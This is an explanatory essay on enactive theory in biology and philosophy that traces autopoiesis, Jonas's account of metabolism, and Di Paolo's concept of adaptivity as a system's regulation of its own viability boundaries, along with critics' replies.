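# Adaptivity and the regulation of viability boundaries in living and artificial systems

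## What is an autopoietic system, and why was it thought to have a point of view?

Adaptivity is a term from enactive theory, an approach in biology and cognitive science that explains minds by starting with how living things maintain themselves. A system has adaptivity if it can tell when it is drifting towards breakdown and act to turn back. The term took on this meaning in 2005, in a revision of an older argument that any system that produces itself already has a point of view on its world. That argument grew out of the theory of autopoiesis (from the Greek for self-production), which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in Santiago around 1970.

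Maturana and Varela started by asking what makes something alive. Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself* sorts the usual scientific answers into lists of ingredients, such as the molecules and reactions that living things contain, and lists of characteristics, such as metabolism, growth, self-replication and evolution. Maturana had tried listing characteristics for his medical students, but he recalls in his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) that he could not know when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was. He and Varela looked instead for one form of organisation that all living things share, whatever their ingredients.

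### A cell that makes itself

A bacterium is an example of an autopoietic system. Inside it, a network of chemical reactions turns nutrients into proteins, nucleic acids and fats. Some of these products assemble into the membrane around the cell. The membrane keeps the reacting molecules close together. Without it they would drift apart and the reactions would stop, including the ones that make the membrane. The cell's parts keep breaking down, so the network has to keep replacing them. If production falls behind decay for long enough, the membrane fails and the contents disperse.

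Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. Through their interactions, these components must continually regenerate the network that produced them. They must also make the network a distinct unit by setting its boundary in the space where they exist. In the bacterium, the enzymes and other working molecules do most of the regenerating, and the membrane is mainly what makes the network a distinct unit.

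Many organised things are not autopoietic. A car contains many linked processes, but running the engine does not make its pistons, which were made in a factory by processes unrelated to how the car works. A crystal's components are arranged in a strict order, but they do not produce one another. A virus is not autopoietic either, because the host cell makes its coat and genetic material. Maturana and Varela call machines like the car "allopoietic" because their operation produces something other than themselves.

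The *organisation* of a system is the set of relations that must hold for it to be the kind of thing it is. Its *structure* is the actual components and the actual relations between them at a given moment. A cell's structure changes constantly as it replaces its molecules, swells, shrinks and alters its chemistry, but its organisation remains the same for as long as it lives. Maturana and Varela therefore class autopoietic systems with homeostatic machines, which hold some variable steady, and add that the variable in this case is the system's own organisation. So a cell can recover from a disturbance without returning to its previous state, as long as the network still produces itself.

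According to Maturana and Varela, the network in a cell has to produce several kinds of relations. Some determine which molecules end up next to each other, for example through membranes. Others determine which components the cell makes, as when DNA specifies proteins and enzymes act on particular substances. Still others determine the order and speed of events, largely through small molecules that speed up or slow down reactions, so that each reaction depends on the state of the whole network. Maturana and Varela treat assigning each kind of relation to one class of molecule as an observer's convenience, since in the cell all these relations arise together wherever processes meet.

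They also made a much bolder claim, that autopoiesis is necessary and sufficient for life, so any physical system with this organisation is alive. *Autopoiesis* (1974), an early English-language paper by Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, included a computer simulation of a minimal case. The simulation did not count as alive, because the claim covers only physical systems, but it showed that the conditions for autopoiesis could be stated precisely enough to program.

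### How surroundings act on such a system

Maturana came to his view of organism and environment through work on colour vision in pigeons. From 1964 he and his colleagues tried to match the activity of cells in the retina to the coloured objects in front of the eye, but they could not explain colour experience that way. They had more success comparing retinal activity with the colours that a subject reports seeing. Maturana concluded more generally that the outside world only triggers activity in the nervous system, and that the nervous system itself determines the form of that activity.

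The general version of this idea, structural determinism, is that what a system does next depends only on its present structure. *Cognitive Theories of Maturana and Varela* explains that an outside event can trigger or select a change of state but cannot determine what the change will be. The structure even determines which events can be triggers. If two bacteria are in the same lactose solution but only one has a protein that carries lactose across its membrane, the lactose sets off a chain of reactions in that one and does next to nothing in the other. The lactose still makes a causal difference, but nobody could work out the response from the lactose alone.

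Maturana uses structural coupling to explain why organisms suit their surroundings so well. Structural coupling is the ongoing mutual influence of a system and its environment that does not destroy the system's organisation. For example, a bacterium takes up sugar and releases acid. The acid changes the liquid around it, and the changed liquid triggers further changes in the bacterium, so each helps to shape the other's history. A biologist who observes the bacterium later finds that it fits the liquid well. To achieve this fit, the bacterium only had to undergo changes that left its self-producing network intact, and it did not need an internal representation of the liquid.

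Maturana and Varela write that a physical autopoietic system disintegrates when interference goes beyond what it can compensate for, and that its structure determines how much it can compensate for. Later work calls the range of states in which a system keeps its organisation the viability set, and the edge of that range the viability boundary. For example, a person's core temperature normally stays close to 37 °C. For most adults, a fever of 39 °C is well inside the set, but a few degrees more can kill, and so can severe cooling. The limits also depend on one another, because heat that a healthy adult would survive may be fatal to someone already short of water. So it helps to think of each state as a combination of values (temperature, water, blood sugar and so on) and of the viability set as all the combinations that the body can live with.

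### The original theory had no room for purpose

Maturana and Varela described living systems as "purposeless systems". They refused to explain a cell's membrane by saying that the cell makes it *in order to* stay alive, though that would be a natural thing to say.

The argument starts from ordinary machines. The same electric motor can pump water or turn a fan. Its purpose changes with its use, but the relations between its parts stay the same. Maturana and Varela conclude that purpose belongs to an observer's description of the machine in some wider setting. They treat function the same way. To say that a part works for the sake of a later result, an observer has to consider the earlier and later states together and connect them. The system has only its present structure, from which its next state follows. They allow that talk of purpose can help a listener understand what a machine does,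 but they deny that it refers to any process in the machine.

They extended the ban to coding, information and regulation. They regarded regulation as a designer's way of describing events that happen in a certain order and at certain speeds. Excluding regulation matters here because adaptivity is a kind of regulation, so anyone who attributes adaptivity literally to organisms has to reject this part of the 1980 theory.

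*Feeling the signs* notes that Varela's later version of autopoiesis differs from the account he first gave with Maturana. *Living systems* compares the autopoietic and enactive approaches on whether the language of purpose, agency and valuation belongs in the study of life. Varela's position changed more because he encountered a philosopher's work than because of a new finding about cells.

### Jonas on metabolism

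From the early 1950s, the philosopher Hans Jonas developed an account of the organism centred on metabolism. Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone by keeping its matter, an organism remains the same organism by exchanging its matter, as it takes in food, builds itself from it and gives off waste. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, quote Jonas as saying that if an organism ever did coincide with the sum of its matter, it would have ceased to live.

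Jonas saw a kind of freedom in this, since the living form does not depend on any particular batch of molecules. But this freedom comes with need, because an organism can do without its current molecules only by continually replacing them. Unlike a stone, which needs nothing to remain a stone, an organism can fail to get what it needs, and so it has something to lose.

Enactive writers call a system precarious if its processes would run down without the system's own activity to sustain them. A bacterium that stops working comes apart even in calm surroundings. A vase on a high shelf may fall and break, but it is not precarious in this sense, because it does nothing to remain a vase and will still be there in a hundred years if nobody touches it.

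Jonas moved from need to concern. He held that organisms are occupied with their own continuation, and that even the simplest of them therefore has a subjective perspective. His evidence was our own experience. As living beings, we know what it is to strive to go on, and he thought this lets us recognise striving elsewhere, for instance in bacteria that swim away from a harmful chemical. He offered no experiment to persuade a sceptic who sees only chemistry in the swimming. He thought that observers who set aside their own experience of being alive would be discarding their best evidence.

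Jonas was also suspicious of talk about regulation. While Maturana and Varela thought it put an observer's purposes into the organism, he thought that a merely cybernetic description, in terms of feedback and control, left out the organism's own perspective.

### Weber and Varela's argument

Andreas Weber and Varela brought the two lines of thought together in *Life after Kant*, published the year after Varela died. The title refers to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790), in which he described an organism as both cause and effect of itself, because its parts and the whole exist through each other. Kant held that human beings cannot help judging such things as purposive, but cannot know whether the purposes are really there. Weber and Varela believe that we can now know, because autopoiesis explains scientifically how a thing can produce itself, and Jonas explains why such a thing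 has a stake in the outcome.

Step A goes from self-production to a norm. An autopoietic system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, so what belongs to it does not depend on where an observer draws the line. This activity also keeps the system in existence. Weber and Varela conclude that a self-producing system has a basic purpose, which is to maintain its own identity. Later enactive writers say that such a system has a norm, a standard by which a state or an act is better or worse for the system itself. A car can also run well or badly, but only by the standards of the people who build and drive it, whereas a cell's standard comes from the process that makes the cell. The standard matters because the system is precarious. If the system could not fail to continue, it could not fall short of the standard.

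Weber and Varela distinguish autopoiesis from self-organisation in general. Many physical patterns, such as whirlpools, form by themselves and last only while energy flows through them. Weber and Varela think autopoiesis also involves an individual that stands in a relation to itself, and that this is where concern comes from.

Step B extends the norm to the organism's surroundings, which it has to draw on to keep producing itself. Things it encounters may help its self-production, hinder it or make no difference, and Weber and Varela hold that the system evaluates each encounter accordingly. (The 2005 criticism is directed at this step.) Things thus acquire a positive or negative value for the organism, and it approaches or avoids them. Their example, from an earlier paper by Varela, is a bacterium swimming up a sucrose gradient. Sucrose can form gradients and cross a membrane because of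 its physics and chemistry, whether or not bacteria exist, but it becomes food only when a metabolism uses it in a way that lets the bacterium carry on.

Autopoietic theorists distinguish an organism's environment from its world. The environment is everything that physically affects the organism. The world is that environment as the organism evaluates it, and it is far smaller, because most of what happens around a bacterium has no bearing on whether it survives. The organism can't invent its world at will, since no evaluation could replace the sucrose a bacterium feeds on if it ran out.

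Enactive theorists use the term *sense-making* for a system's evaluation of what it meets as good, bad or neutral for itself. Step C is the conclusion that every autopoietic system is a sense-maker, which follows if every such system has a norm and evaluates its encounters by that norm. In this literature, a system has a point of view if things count as good or bad from a position that the system occupies by producing itself. On this account, even a single cell has a point of view, without a brain. Weber and Varela are more cautious about animals. They do not regard a multicellular organism as a second-order autopoietic unit, and they say that it inherits its sense-making through its nervous system, a matter they leave to other works.

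They also use stronger words than the three steps require, writing about subjectivity, and at one point sensation, in the simplest organisms. A reader can accept that a bacterium evaluates sucrose in the sense of step B and still doubt that it feels anything.

Weber and Varela's argument adds no new force or ingredient to the cell. They accept that one can describe the loop of metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do. But they maintain that the same loop also immediately establishes a perspective. On their view, a self-producing system needs no further mechanism for things to matter to it.

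## Why does self-production alone not explain sense-making?

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo criticized Weber and Varela's argument. He accepted step A, that a self-producing system has a purpose of its own, and he wanted to keep the idea that organisms are sense-makers. He objected to step B, that such a system therefore evaluates what it meets by whether it helps or hinders self-production. Di Paolo thought this evaluation needed an explanation, which the definition of autopoiesis did not supply.

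### The argument against step B

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system either is autopoietic or is not. The definition has no room for degrees.
2. So the norm that comes from autopoiesis alone sorts conditions into only two groups: those in which the system goes on producing itself and those in which it stops.
3. A living system never finds itself on the wrong side of this norm, because by then it no longer exists. An observer can examine the remains and see that self-production has failed, but the system cannot.
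4. Sense-making means evaluating things as better or worse while the system is alive to encounter them.
5. This requires differences of value among the conditions that the system survives, and the two-way norm provides none.
6. So a system could be autopoietic without making sense of anything, and step B does not follow.

The first premise can hold even though cells often die gradually. An overheated cell can spend some time with only part of its chemistry running, and two biologists might disagree about when it stopped producing itself. But a blurred line between living and dead does not provide a scale of better and worse among living cells. Someone could construct such a scale, for instance by measuring what share of its parts a cell still replaces. That would add to the definition, however, and the cell would still need some way of responding to its own position on the scale.

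*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* gives a small worked example of the two-way norm. The game of Life is a grid of squares that all switch on or off at the same time, according to how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that re-forms one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The paper applies Maturana and Varela's concepts to this pattern. It divides everything that could disturb the glider into destructive and nondestructive perturbations, then maps the glider's reaction to each one it survives. However detailed the map is, the division gives no reason to call one survivable perturbation better for the glider than another.

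For an organism, this is a serious gap. Cummins (2020), in *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account*, points out that a theory with only the two-way norm seems to leave no room for stress, illness or fatigue. A sick cell is still producing itself, so by that norm it is doing as well as a healthy one. Cummins also agrees with the third premise, writing that the difference between existing and not existing never played any part in the workings of the cell that has died.

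### The cliff and the sugar

Di Paolo's first example is a fall from a cliff. Suppose that a goat loses its footing on a cliff 100 metres high. It will fall for about four and a half seconds, and in that time its cells go on making proteins and repairing membranes as they did on the ledge. Its structural coupling with the air around it continues too. The goat preserves its autopoiesis all the way down and loses it on impact. Until then, by the two-way norm, falling is no worse than standing on the ledge. (Weber and Varela do not count a many-celled animal as an autopoietic unit in its own right, but one could equally imagine a bacterium in a droplet that is sliding towards a hot plate.)

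Most people would say that things became much worse for the goat when it slipped, because they connect the fall with the impact that will follow. Maturana and Varela had already argued that it is an observer who connects an earlier state with a later one. For the danger to count as a danger for the goat during the fall, something in the goat has to make that connection, and self-production does not. A falling goat can do little to save itself, but the example concerns whether its situation is already bad from its own position, and autopoiesis provides no basis for answering that until the goat is dead.

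The second example, which Weber and Varela used themselves, is a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient. Suppose the bacterium already has enough sugar to replace its parts as fast as they break down, and there is more sugar nearby. Weber and Varela would say that it swims there because sugar has a positive value for it. Di Paolo replies, in a sentence that Cummins quotes, that "improving the conditions of self-production is not part of the definition of autopoiesis".

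A second bacterium that stayed where it was would also produce itself, so it would meet the definition as fully as the first. If the sugar around it later ran out, it might starve while the first survived, but until then autopoiesis provides no ground for saying that the first is doing better. Di Paolo accepts that real bacteria swim towards sugar and benefit from it, but he argues that being autopoietic is not enough to explain the swimming and that something else about them must be involved.

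Barandiaran and Moreno divide the explanation in a similar way in *Adaptivity: From Metabolism to Behavior* (2008). They think a basic metabolism may be enough to give a natural origin to purpose and to the difference between working well and badly. They argue that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem that remains part of the organism but is partly decoupled from the rest of it, so that its activity can vary without simply following the reactions it regulates.

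### Conservation and homeostasis

Weber and Varela might answer that a system cannot maintain itself without some effort to stay alive. The original theory gives this answer some support, since Maturana and Varela classed autopoietic systems with homeostatic machines. Di Paolo responds that "self-maintenance" can mean two things.

Self-maintenance can mean passive conservation, in which something stays the same through a series of changes. When wood burns in a sealed container, the total mass stays the same, although nothing in the container measures or corrects it. Self-maintenance can also mean active homeostasis, in which a system responds to a departure from its normal range and reverses it. For example, a person who starts to overheat sweats and cools down again.

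The definition of autopoiesis supports only the passive meaning. A system meets the definition as long as each change it undergoes happens to leave the self-producing network in place. The definition does not require the system to respond to threats.

Organisation itself also could not be the variable in an ordinary homeostatic mechanism. A thermostat can correct a room's temperature because it keeps working when the temperature is slightly wrong. On Maturana and Varela's account, organisation is either intact or lost, so a system has nothing to correct while its organisation is intact and no longer exists once it is lost. A cell that actively protects its organisation therefore has to regulate something else that varies by degree, such as its store of sugar, and the definition of autopoiesis does not mention any such quantity.

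The computer simulation that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974 fits the passive reading. A catalyst turns particles of raw material into links, which join into a closed chain around it. Links decay at random, and when one does, a spare link inside the chain may drift into the gap and close it. The chain often survives, but no part of the program keeps track of the gaps or makes more links when gaps become frequent. Varela and his colleagues nevertheless presented the simulation as a minimal case of autopoietic organisation.

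Di Paolo compares the slide from the passive meaning to the active one with a problem in Baruch Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677), which argues that only an external cause can destroy a thing and concludes that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persist in its being. But even if nothing in a thing's own nature tends to destroy it, it may still do nothing for the sake of its survival. A thing may also do something that helps it survive without doing it for that reason. A snowball rolling down a hill picks up snow, which makes it take longer to melt. But it picks up the snow because wet snow sticks, and it would do so even if larger snowballs melted sooner.

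A cell's reactions may all help keep the cell alive without any of them occurring because they do so. Weber and Varela need the stronger claim that reactions occur because they help keep the cell alive. Sugar has value for a bacterium only if its contribution to the bacterium's survival makes some difference to what the bacterium does.

### Did autopoiesis already include adaptivity?

Some enactive writers could accept all of this and still say that Di Paolo attacked a position nobody held. In their view, Varela's later notion of autopoiesis already included adaptivity, even if he did not use the word. They can point out that his account changed after his early work with Maturana. *From autopoiesis to self-optimization* (2023) describes precariousness, adaptivity and agency as ways of making explicit a "hidden complexity" in the original conception. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*,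 a reviewer of Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's book *Evolving Enactivism* denies that there ever were "pure autopoietic versions of enactivism".

This may well be right about what Varela had in mind by 2002. His and Weber's remarks about concern and value suggest that they were thinking of organisms that regulate themselves. But Di Paolo's remark about the sugar already contains his answer, because it concerns what belongs to the definition of autopoiesis. If "autopoiesis" in the later papers means self-production plus regulation, then step B depends on the regulation, and someone still has to explain what that regulation consists of.

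Adaptivity is also unlikely to have been implicit in the original theory, because Maturana and Varela expressly treated regulation as an observer's way of describing events. The 1974 simulation is another problem for this reply, because a program that regulated nothing should not have counted as a minimal case of autopoiesis if adaptivity had been part of the concept from the start.

In *Reply to Commentaries* (2011), Varela's close collaborator Evan Thompson acknowledges problems with the claim that autopoiesis is sufficient for life. When he discusses how a cell's boundary helps regulate the cell's relation to its surroundings, he uses the term "adaptivity", which he credits to Di Paolo.

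A more promising version of the reply would make an empirical claim without changing the definition. Perhaps no chemical network could produce itself for long in changing surroundings without regulating itself, so every autopoietic system we are likely to find is also adaptive. This seems plausible for bacteria. But it would only explain why unregulated autopoietic systems are rare or short-lived, and a short-lived one would still be autopoietic. Di Paolo's conceptual point would still hold, though it might matter little to a biologist who studies only living cells.

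### Do organisms have purposes at all?

Di Paolo wants to add something to autopoiesis so that it can support talk of value. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward instead criticise enactive theory by defending, in *Living systems*, Maturana's view that autopoietic theory was better off without such talk. On this view, a scientist should no more attribute goals, choices or norms to a cell than to a river. Villalobos and Ward do not claim to have proved this, but argue that enactivists have given no good reason to abandon it.

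Villalobos and Ward mainly criticise Thompson's book *Mind in Life* (2007), which derives an organism's point of view from the closed, circular organisation of its processes. An animal's movements affect what it senses, and what it senses affects how it moves. Villalobos and Ward agree that this is a loop, but deny that a loop is directed at anything. A circle, unlike an arrow, has no clear start, end or direction. The environment is one link in the loop, and nothing about the loop itself makes that link the one at which the rest is directed. Villalobos and Ward suspect that we see organisms as directed towards their surroundings because we watch them from those surroundings.

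Thompson also appeals to the organism's selective interaction with its surroundings, such as the bacterium's with sucrose. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame is selective too. It depends on oxygen and not on argon, yet nobody concludes that oxygen is valuable to the flame or that the flame seeks it. The fabric of a chair likewise responds to a sitter's weight but not to their hair colour.

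An enactivist can object that a flame, unlike a cell, does not produce its own components and boundary. Villalobos and Ward are not sure that flames lack the relevant kind of circularity, since a flame and the surrounding gases change each other. They also reply that if neither circular organisation nor selective interaction is enough for purpose on its own, enactivists need to explain why the two together would be.

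Much of this supports Di Paolo. The candle, like his sugar example, shows that depending on something is different from evaluating it. He also has a possible answer to the point about circles. Although a loop has no direction, a system can move towards or away from the edge of its range of survivable states. If the system itself responds differently in the two cases, its activity has a direction that does not depend on an observer's point of view. Villalobos and Ward's argument does not rule this answer out, since they mention adaptivity but choose not to discuss it, and they allow that enactivists might justify their view on other grounds.

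It does challenge step A, which Di Paolo kept. If self-production gives a cell no norm, the cell's death is a failure only by our standards. A mechanism that steered the cell away from death would serve a goal that we had attributed to it. Cummins develops a version of this worry by comparing the standard enactive picture of a bacterium, in which a glucose sensor controls how it swims, to a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile. Making the sensor's response more graded would produce a mechanical version of adaptivity, but Cummins argues that we supply the goals we recognise in such a machine.

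Cummins thinks that people who already regard the cell as a self-producing unity can reasonably agree to describe it as self-regulating too, much as they agree to describe the heart as a pump. Di Paolo wants more than an agreed description, and he can point to a real difference that no observer chose. A thermostat's user sets its target temperature, and the thermostat will survive if the room gets cold, while the limits within which a bacterium can live come from the process that produces it. It is still disputed whether this makes the limits a norm *for* the bacterium, which step A was supposed to establish and Villalobos and Ward deny.

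In a second article, *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, Villalobos and Ward accused the enactive approach of taking an untenable anthropomorphism from Jonas. One commentary, *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, objects that they overlook enactivists' attempt to justify talk of purpose scientifically. Enactivists do attempt this, but the objection helps their case only if they succeed, and Di Paolo had found a gap in an important part of the attempt. A second commentary, *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, replies that the charge of anthropomorphism is ambiguous and could be brought against Villalobos and Ward's own position. Even if that is true, it does not show that bacteria have norms.

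### Norms that only forbid

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett is less concerned with whether organisms have norms than with what kind they have. A proscriptive norm rules some things out and is neutral about everything else. A speed limit, for example, forbids driving too fast but treats all speeds below the limit alike. A prescriptive norm ranks options by how good they are and directs the agent towards the better ones, as when a runner tries to beat her best time.

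Barrett traces the problem to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), an early statement of enactive theory by Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. They rejected the idea that evolution moves organisms towards an optimal design, and adopted a purely proscriptive view, in which an organism may do anything compatible with its survival. Weber and Varela later described self-maintenance as a kind of self-affirmation, which sounds more positive, but Barrett finds it hard to tell whether this goes beyond the earlier view.

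Barrett thinks that Di Paolo leaves the ambiguity in place. An adaptive system aims only to restore its viability. In doing so it may change its structure in a way that improves it, but the improvement is luck. Barrett calls this "proscriptive normativity plus fortuitous change". He adds that, by Di Paolo's own definition, whatever an organism does while it is comfortably within its limits does not seem to count as behaviour.

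Barrett asks whether adaptivity adds enough to autopoiesis, so step B still fails despite his objection. But the objection raises a problem for the sugar example. Di Paolo complained that autopoiesis gives a well-fed bacterium no reason to swim towards more sugar. If adaptivity only requires a bacterium not to drift towards death, it gives a well-fed bacterium that is not drifting no reason to swim either.

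Di Paolo could reply that a bacterium with larger reserves is better off even when its present supply is sufficient, because it is further from starvation. That would give him the comparison his fifth premise required, between two conditions that the bacterium survives. But "better" would still always mean "further from death". Barrett doubts that this can account for the values people find in creating or enjoying things, which often have little to do with staying alive.

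In a later paper with Marieke Rohde and Hanne De Jaegher (2010), Di Paolo developed the idea that one organism may contain several self-sustaining identities, each with its own norms. Barrett agrees that this makes the theory much richer, since an organism could then have something at stake besides its metabolism. But each identity still values only its own continuation, so the proposal doesn't explain why an organism would ever aim to become something new.

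Simply adding prescriptive norms to the theory would create a different problem. In enactive theory, an organism's norms must come from its own activity, and Barrett thinks that positive norms appear to conflict with this requirement. He suggests that enactivists may have to revise their basic idea of value, on which what matters to a living system is continuing to exist in its present form.

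## What is adaptivity, and what does it add?

Step B leaves out what Di Paolo calls adaptivity. He defined it in 2005, and Barandiaran and Moreno quote his definition in full. In outline, a system is adaptive if it can regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings so that, near the edge of its viability set, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the edge from those that lead away, and turns the first kind into the second.

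### The definition, clause by clause

The system only has to do this "in some circumstances". No organism can turn back from every danger, and the falling goat is still an adaptive animal. An organism may also be adaptive towards one danger and not another. For example, people in stale air feel a strong urge to get out because the body responds to a build-up of carbon dioxide, but carbon monoxide can kill them without producing that urge.

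An adaptive system regulates both its own states and its relation to the environment. Someone who is overheating can sweat, which changes the state of the body, or walk into the shade, which changes how the body and its surroundings affect each other.

Di Paolo requires a response only when the system is "sufficiently close to the boundary of viability". The definition doesn't specify a distance, and no single distance would suit every case, because the right one depends on how fast conditions are worsening and how long the response takes. A cell that needs twenty minutes to make the enzymes for a new food has to start making them while it can still last at least twenty minutes on the old one.

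An adaptive system distinguishes tendencies, the directions in which its state is changing. Two patients may both have a temperature of 39 °C, but one is getting hotter and the other is cooling down. A mechanism that registered only the present temperature would treat them alike, so an adaptive system also needs a way to register change. Even a bacterium can have one. Barandiaran and Moreno describe how *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, compares the concentration of a chemical that attracts it at different times and adjusts the rotation of its flagella, the filaments that propel it.

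Finally, the response has to keep the system from reaching the boundary "with an outward velocity". Suppose *r* is a cell's energy reserve above the minimum it needs to survive, so the boundary is at *r* = 0. The rate of change, d*r*/d*t*, is the cell's tendency, and a negative rate is an outward velocity. If the cell has 20 units left and loses 4 a minute, it will reach the boundary in five minutes. If it halves its consumption, it will take ten minutes but still die, because it will be losing 2 units a minute when it reaches the boundary.

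The cell can meet the requirement by finding food, which makes d*r*/d*t* positive. It can also keep reducing its rate of loss as the reserve shrinks. If the loss rate stays proportional to what is left (d*r*/d*t* = −*kr*, with *k* a positive constant), the reserve shrinks but never reaches zero. So an adaptive system may settle at a worse level than it started at, as long as it stops before reaching the viability boundary.

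### Why a system needs both monitoring and response

A cell might contain a protein that changes shape whenever the cell's sugar store is shrinking, while nothing else in the cell depends on the protein's shape. A biologist could use the protein as a gauge, but the cell itself would starve or survive exactly as it would without the protein.

A cell might make repair enzymes at a constant rate. The enzymes would often save it. But it would make as many in the dark as in strong sunlight, which damages its DNA, so nothing it does would treat sunlight as worse than darkness. An observer who knows about the damage could call the enzymes useful, just as an observer could call extra snow useful to a rolling snowball.

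The cell might instead make more enzymes in response to mounting damage, roughly as *E. coli* switches on a set of repair genes when its DNA is damaged. It would then treat two situations differently while alive in both, because one is taking it towards its limit. Step B needed this distinction, and the two-way norm could not provide it. Di Paolo concludes that an autopoietic system makes sense of its world if it is also adaptive.

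### Robustness without adaptivity

A system can survive many disturbances without being adaptive. Robustness is the ability to survive a range of disturbances by any means, and Barandiaran and Moreno regard adaptive regulation as only one of them. A candle flame survives a light draught because it has some margin before it goes out, but it cannot compensate when conditions change. A more complex chemical network may recover from a disturbance because its reactions adjust to one another.

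Chemists have made very simple candidates for autopoiesis out of vesicles, which are tiny closed bags of fatty molecules in water. In some of these, a reaction at the membrane turns an ingredient from the surroundings into more membrane molecules. If the vesicle loses a piece of its membrane, the remaining molecules close the gap, because fatty molecules pack together in water, and newly made ones join them. This repairs the damage, but nothing in the vesicle registers the loss or speeds up production to make up for it. The vesicle is robust within certain limits, but its activity is not sensitive to whether it is approaching them.

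Di Paolo contrasts such vesicles with the Chemoton, which the chemical engineer Tibor Gánti devised in the early 1970s as a model of the simplest living thing. The Chemoton has three linked cycles of reactions. A metabolic cycle turns food into unfinished membrane molecules and building blocks for a template, a long molecule that serves as a mould for copies of itself. The template copies itself only once its building blocks have passed a certain concentration. The copying releases a by-product, which combines with the unfinished membrane molecules and completes them.

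When food is plentiful, material builds up inside the Chemoton, water follows it in, and the pressure rises, which could burst the membrane if unchecked. But the same build-up raises the building blocks above the threshold at which the template starts copying itself. Copying makes more of the by-product available, so the membrane grows, the contents have more room, and the pressure drops. Di Paolo treats the Chemoton as a minimal case of adaptivity because, unlike the vesicle, it makes more membrane when its contents strain the existing membrane.

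### Better and worse among the living

Unlike autopoiesis, adaptivity comes in degrees. One organism may respond to more dangers than another, or turn back from a point closer to its viability boundary. Barandiaran and Moreno give the example of *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside certain insects. Its surroundings hardly change, and its adaptive mechanisms have degenerated. It is alive, since it feeds and reproduces, but they do not count it as an adaptive agent. They also write that all present-day organisms have adaptivity, so they presumably think *Buchnera* has kept a little.

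An adaptive system need not find the best response either. A bacterium that escapes a poison by a long, wandering route has still turned back from the boundary, even if a shorter route was available.

Later accounts of adaptivity include more than avoiding the viability boundary. Barandiaran and Moreno add that organisms usually also try to improve their condition, directed by a graded "sense of well-being". In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson say that adaptive systems register whether conditions are improving or deteriorating, and they write of a system's "continued existence and flourishing". This would partly answer Barrett's complaint that enactive norms are only prohibitions, though it goes beyond the 2005 definition.

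Di Paolo can also answer part of the complaint another way, because adaptive mechanisms can build on one another. When a person's blood sugar falls between meals, the liver keeps it from dropping dangerously low by releasing sugar from a store that lasts about a day. Hunger usually makes the person eat long before the store is empty. The states with a well-filled store form a smaller region *R* inside the viability set *V*, and hunger helps keep the body in *R*. Leaving *R* is not fatal, but the body then has less stored sugar to draw on in the next emergency.

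A similar arrangement would give the well-fed bacterium the reason it lacked to swim towards more sugar. The norm would still only forbid something, but it would apply much earlier. Few encounters would be entirely neutral for an organism with many such layers.

Adaptivity also helps explain stress, fatigue and illness. On a hot day, a runner's temperature rises a little and then levels off because she is sweating hard. She is under stress, since her body is holding its position near a limit only by constant effort. After two hours she is short of water and energy and less able to correct a further rise, which is one form of fatigue. If her temperature control then starts to fail, she is ill, and heat that she would normally tolerate may kill her. Her cells produce themselves throughout, but the effort her body needs to turn back from the boundary and its remaining capacity to do so both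 change.

On this account, something can also be bad for an organism without meaning anything to it. Carbon monoxide threatens a person's self-production, so it is bad by the norm in step A. But if the body does not register the danger or respond to it, the person has not made sense of it. Weber and Varela's argument did not account for such cases, in which a norm applies to an organism that does not grasp it.

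### Regulation has a direction in time

Maturana and Varela left it to the observer to connect an organism's earlier and later states. If the organism is adaptive, some of that connection is in the organism itself, as a thought experiment about reversed time can show.

If you filmed a bacterium for an hour and played the film backwards, you would see waste turning back into food, which would break the laws of physics. But if you checked only whether the cell's organisation was intact in each frame, you would get the same answers in either direction, because the frames are the same.

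In the original film, the sugar store shrinks while the bacterium drifts. When the store is low, the bacterium starts swimming towards sugar, the store fills up, and the swimming stops. In the reversed film, the store shrinks while the bacterium swims and refills by itself after the bacterium stops, so swimming now takes the cell towards danger. We therefore need to know the order of events to tell whether the bacterium is regulating itself.

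In a passage quoted in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), Di Paolo describes an adaptive act as an event with distinct phases. It begins when the system senses a negative tendency and builds as the adaptive mechanism switches on. It succeeds when the tendency reverses and ends when the mechanism switches off. The bacterium can respond to a change already under way, which matters because of where it would lead, without picturing its own death.

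A thermostat would pass the same test, since a reversed film of one would show a room getting colder while the heating was on. So a direction in time does not distinguish organisms from machines, and Di Paolo still relies on step A to do that.

### Does adaptivity need a dedicated part?

The 2005 definition specifies what an adaptive system achieves but not how. Di Paolo allows that adaptivity may emerge from the whole network's activity, without a dedicated regulatory part. Barandiaran and Moreno require a partly decoupled subsystem, arguing that whatever detects a tendency and compensates for it must have its own dynamics, distinct from those of the process it acts on. One could add that without this distinction, registering a change would be no different from merely undergoing it.

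*Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) develops this view in detail. A cell's basic self-producing network already contains many controls, such as enzymes, which affect how fast reactions go, and membranes, which affect where molecules can move. Bich and colleagues call these first-order controls and reserve "regulation" for second-order control, in which a dedicated subsystem acts on the first-order controls.

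This excludes much of what biologists usually call regulation. In many cells, for example, a chain of reactions makes a useful product, and when the product builds up, it binds to an enzyme early in the chain and slows that enzyme down. Bich and colleagues classify this as dynamic stability, the tendency of a network to settle into a steady state as its parts adjust to one another, though they admit it is a borderline case. The only controller is the enzyme, and its activity depends directly on the amount of product.

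Their main example of regulation proper is the lac operon, a group of genes that *E. coli* uses to make three enzymes for digesting lactose. A repressor protein binds to the DNA and blocks the genes until lactose is present. Another protein has to help start the copying of the genes, and it does this only when glucose, the more efficient food, is scarce. The cell therefore makes the enzymes when it has lactose and lacks glucose, and saves resources at other times.

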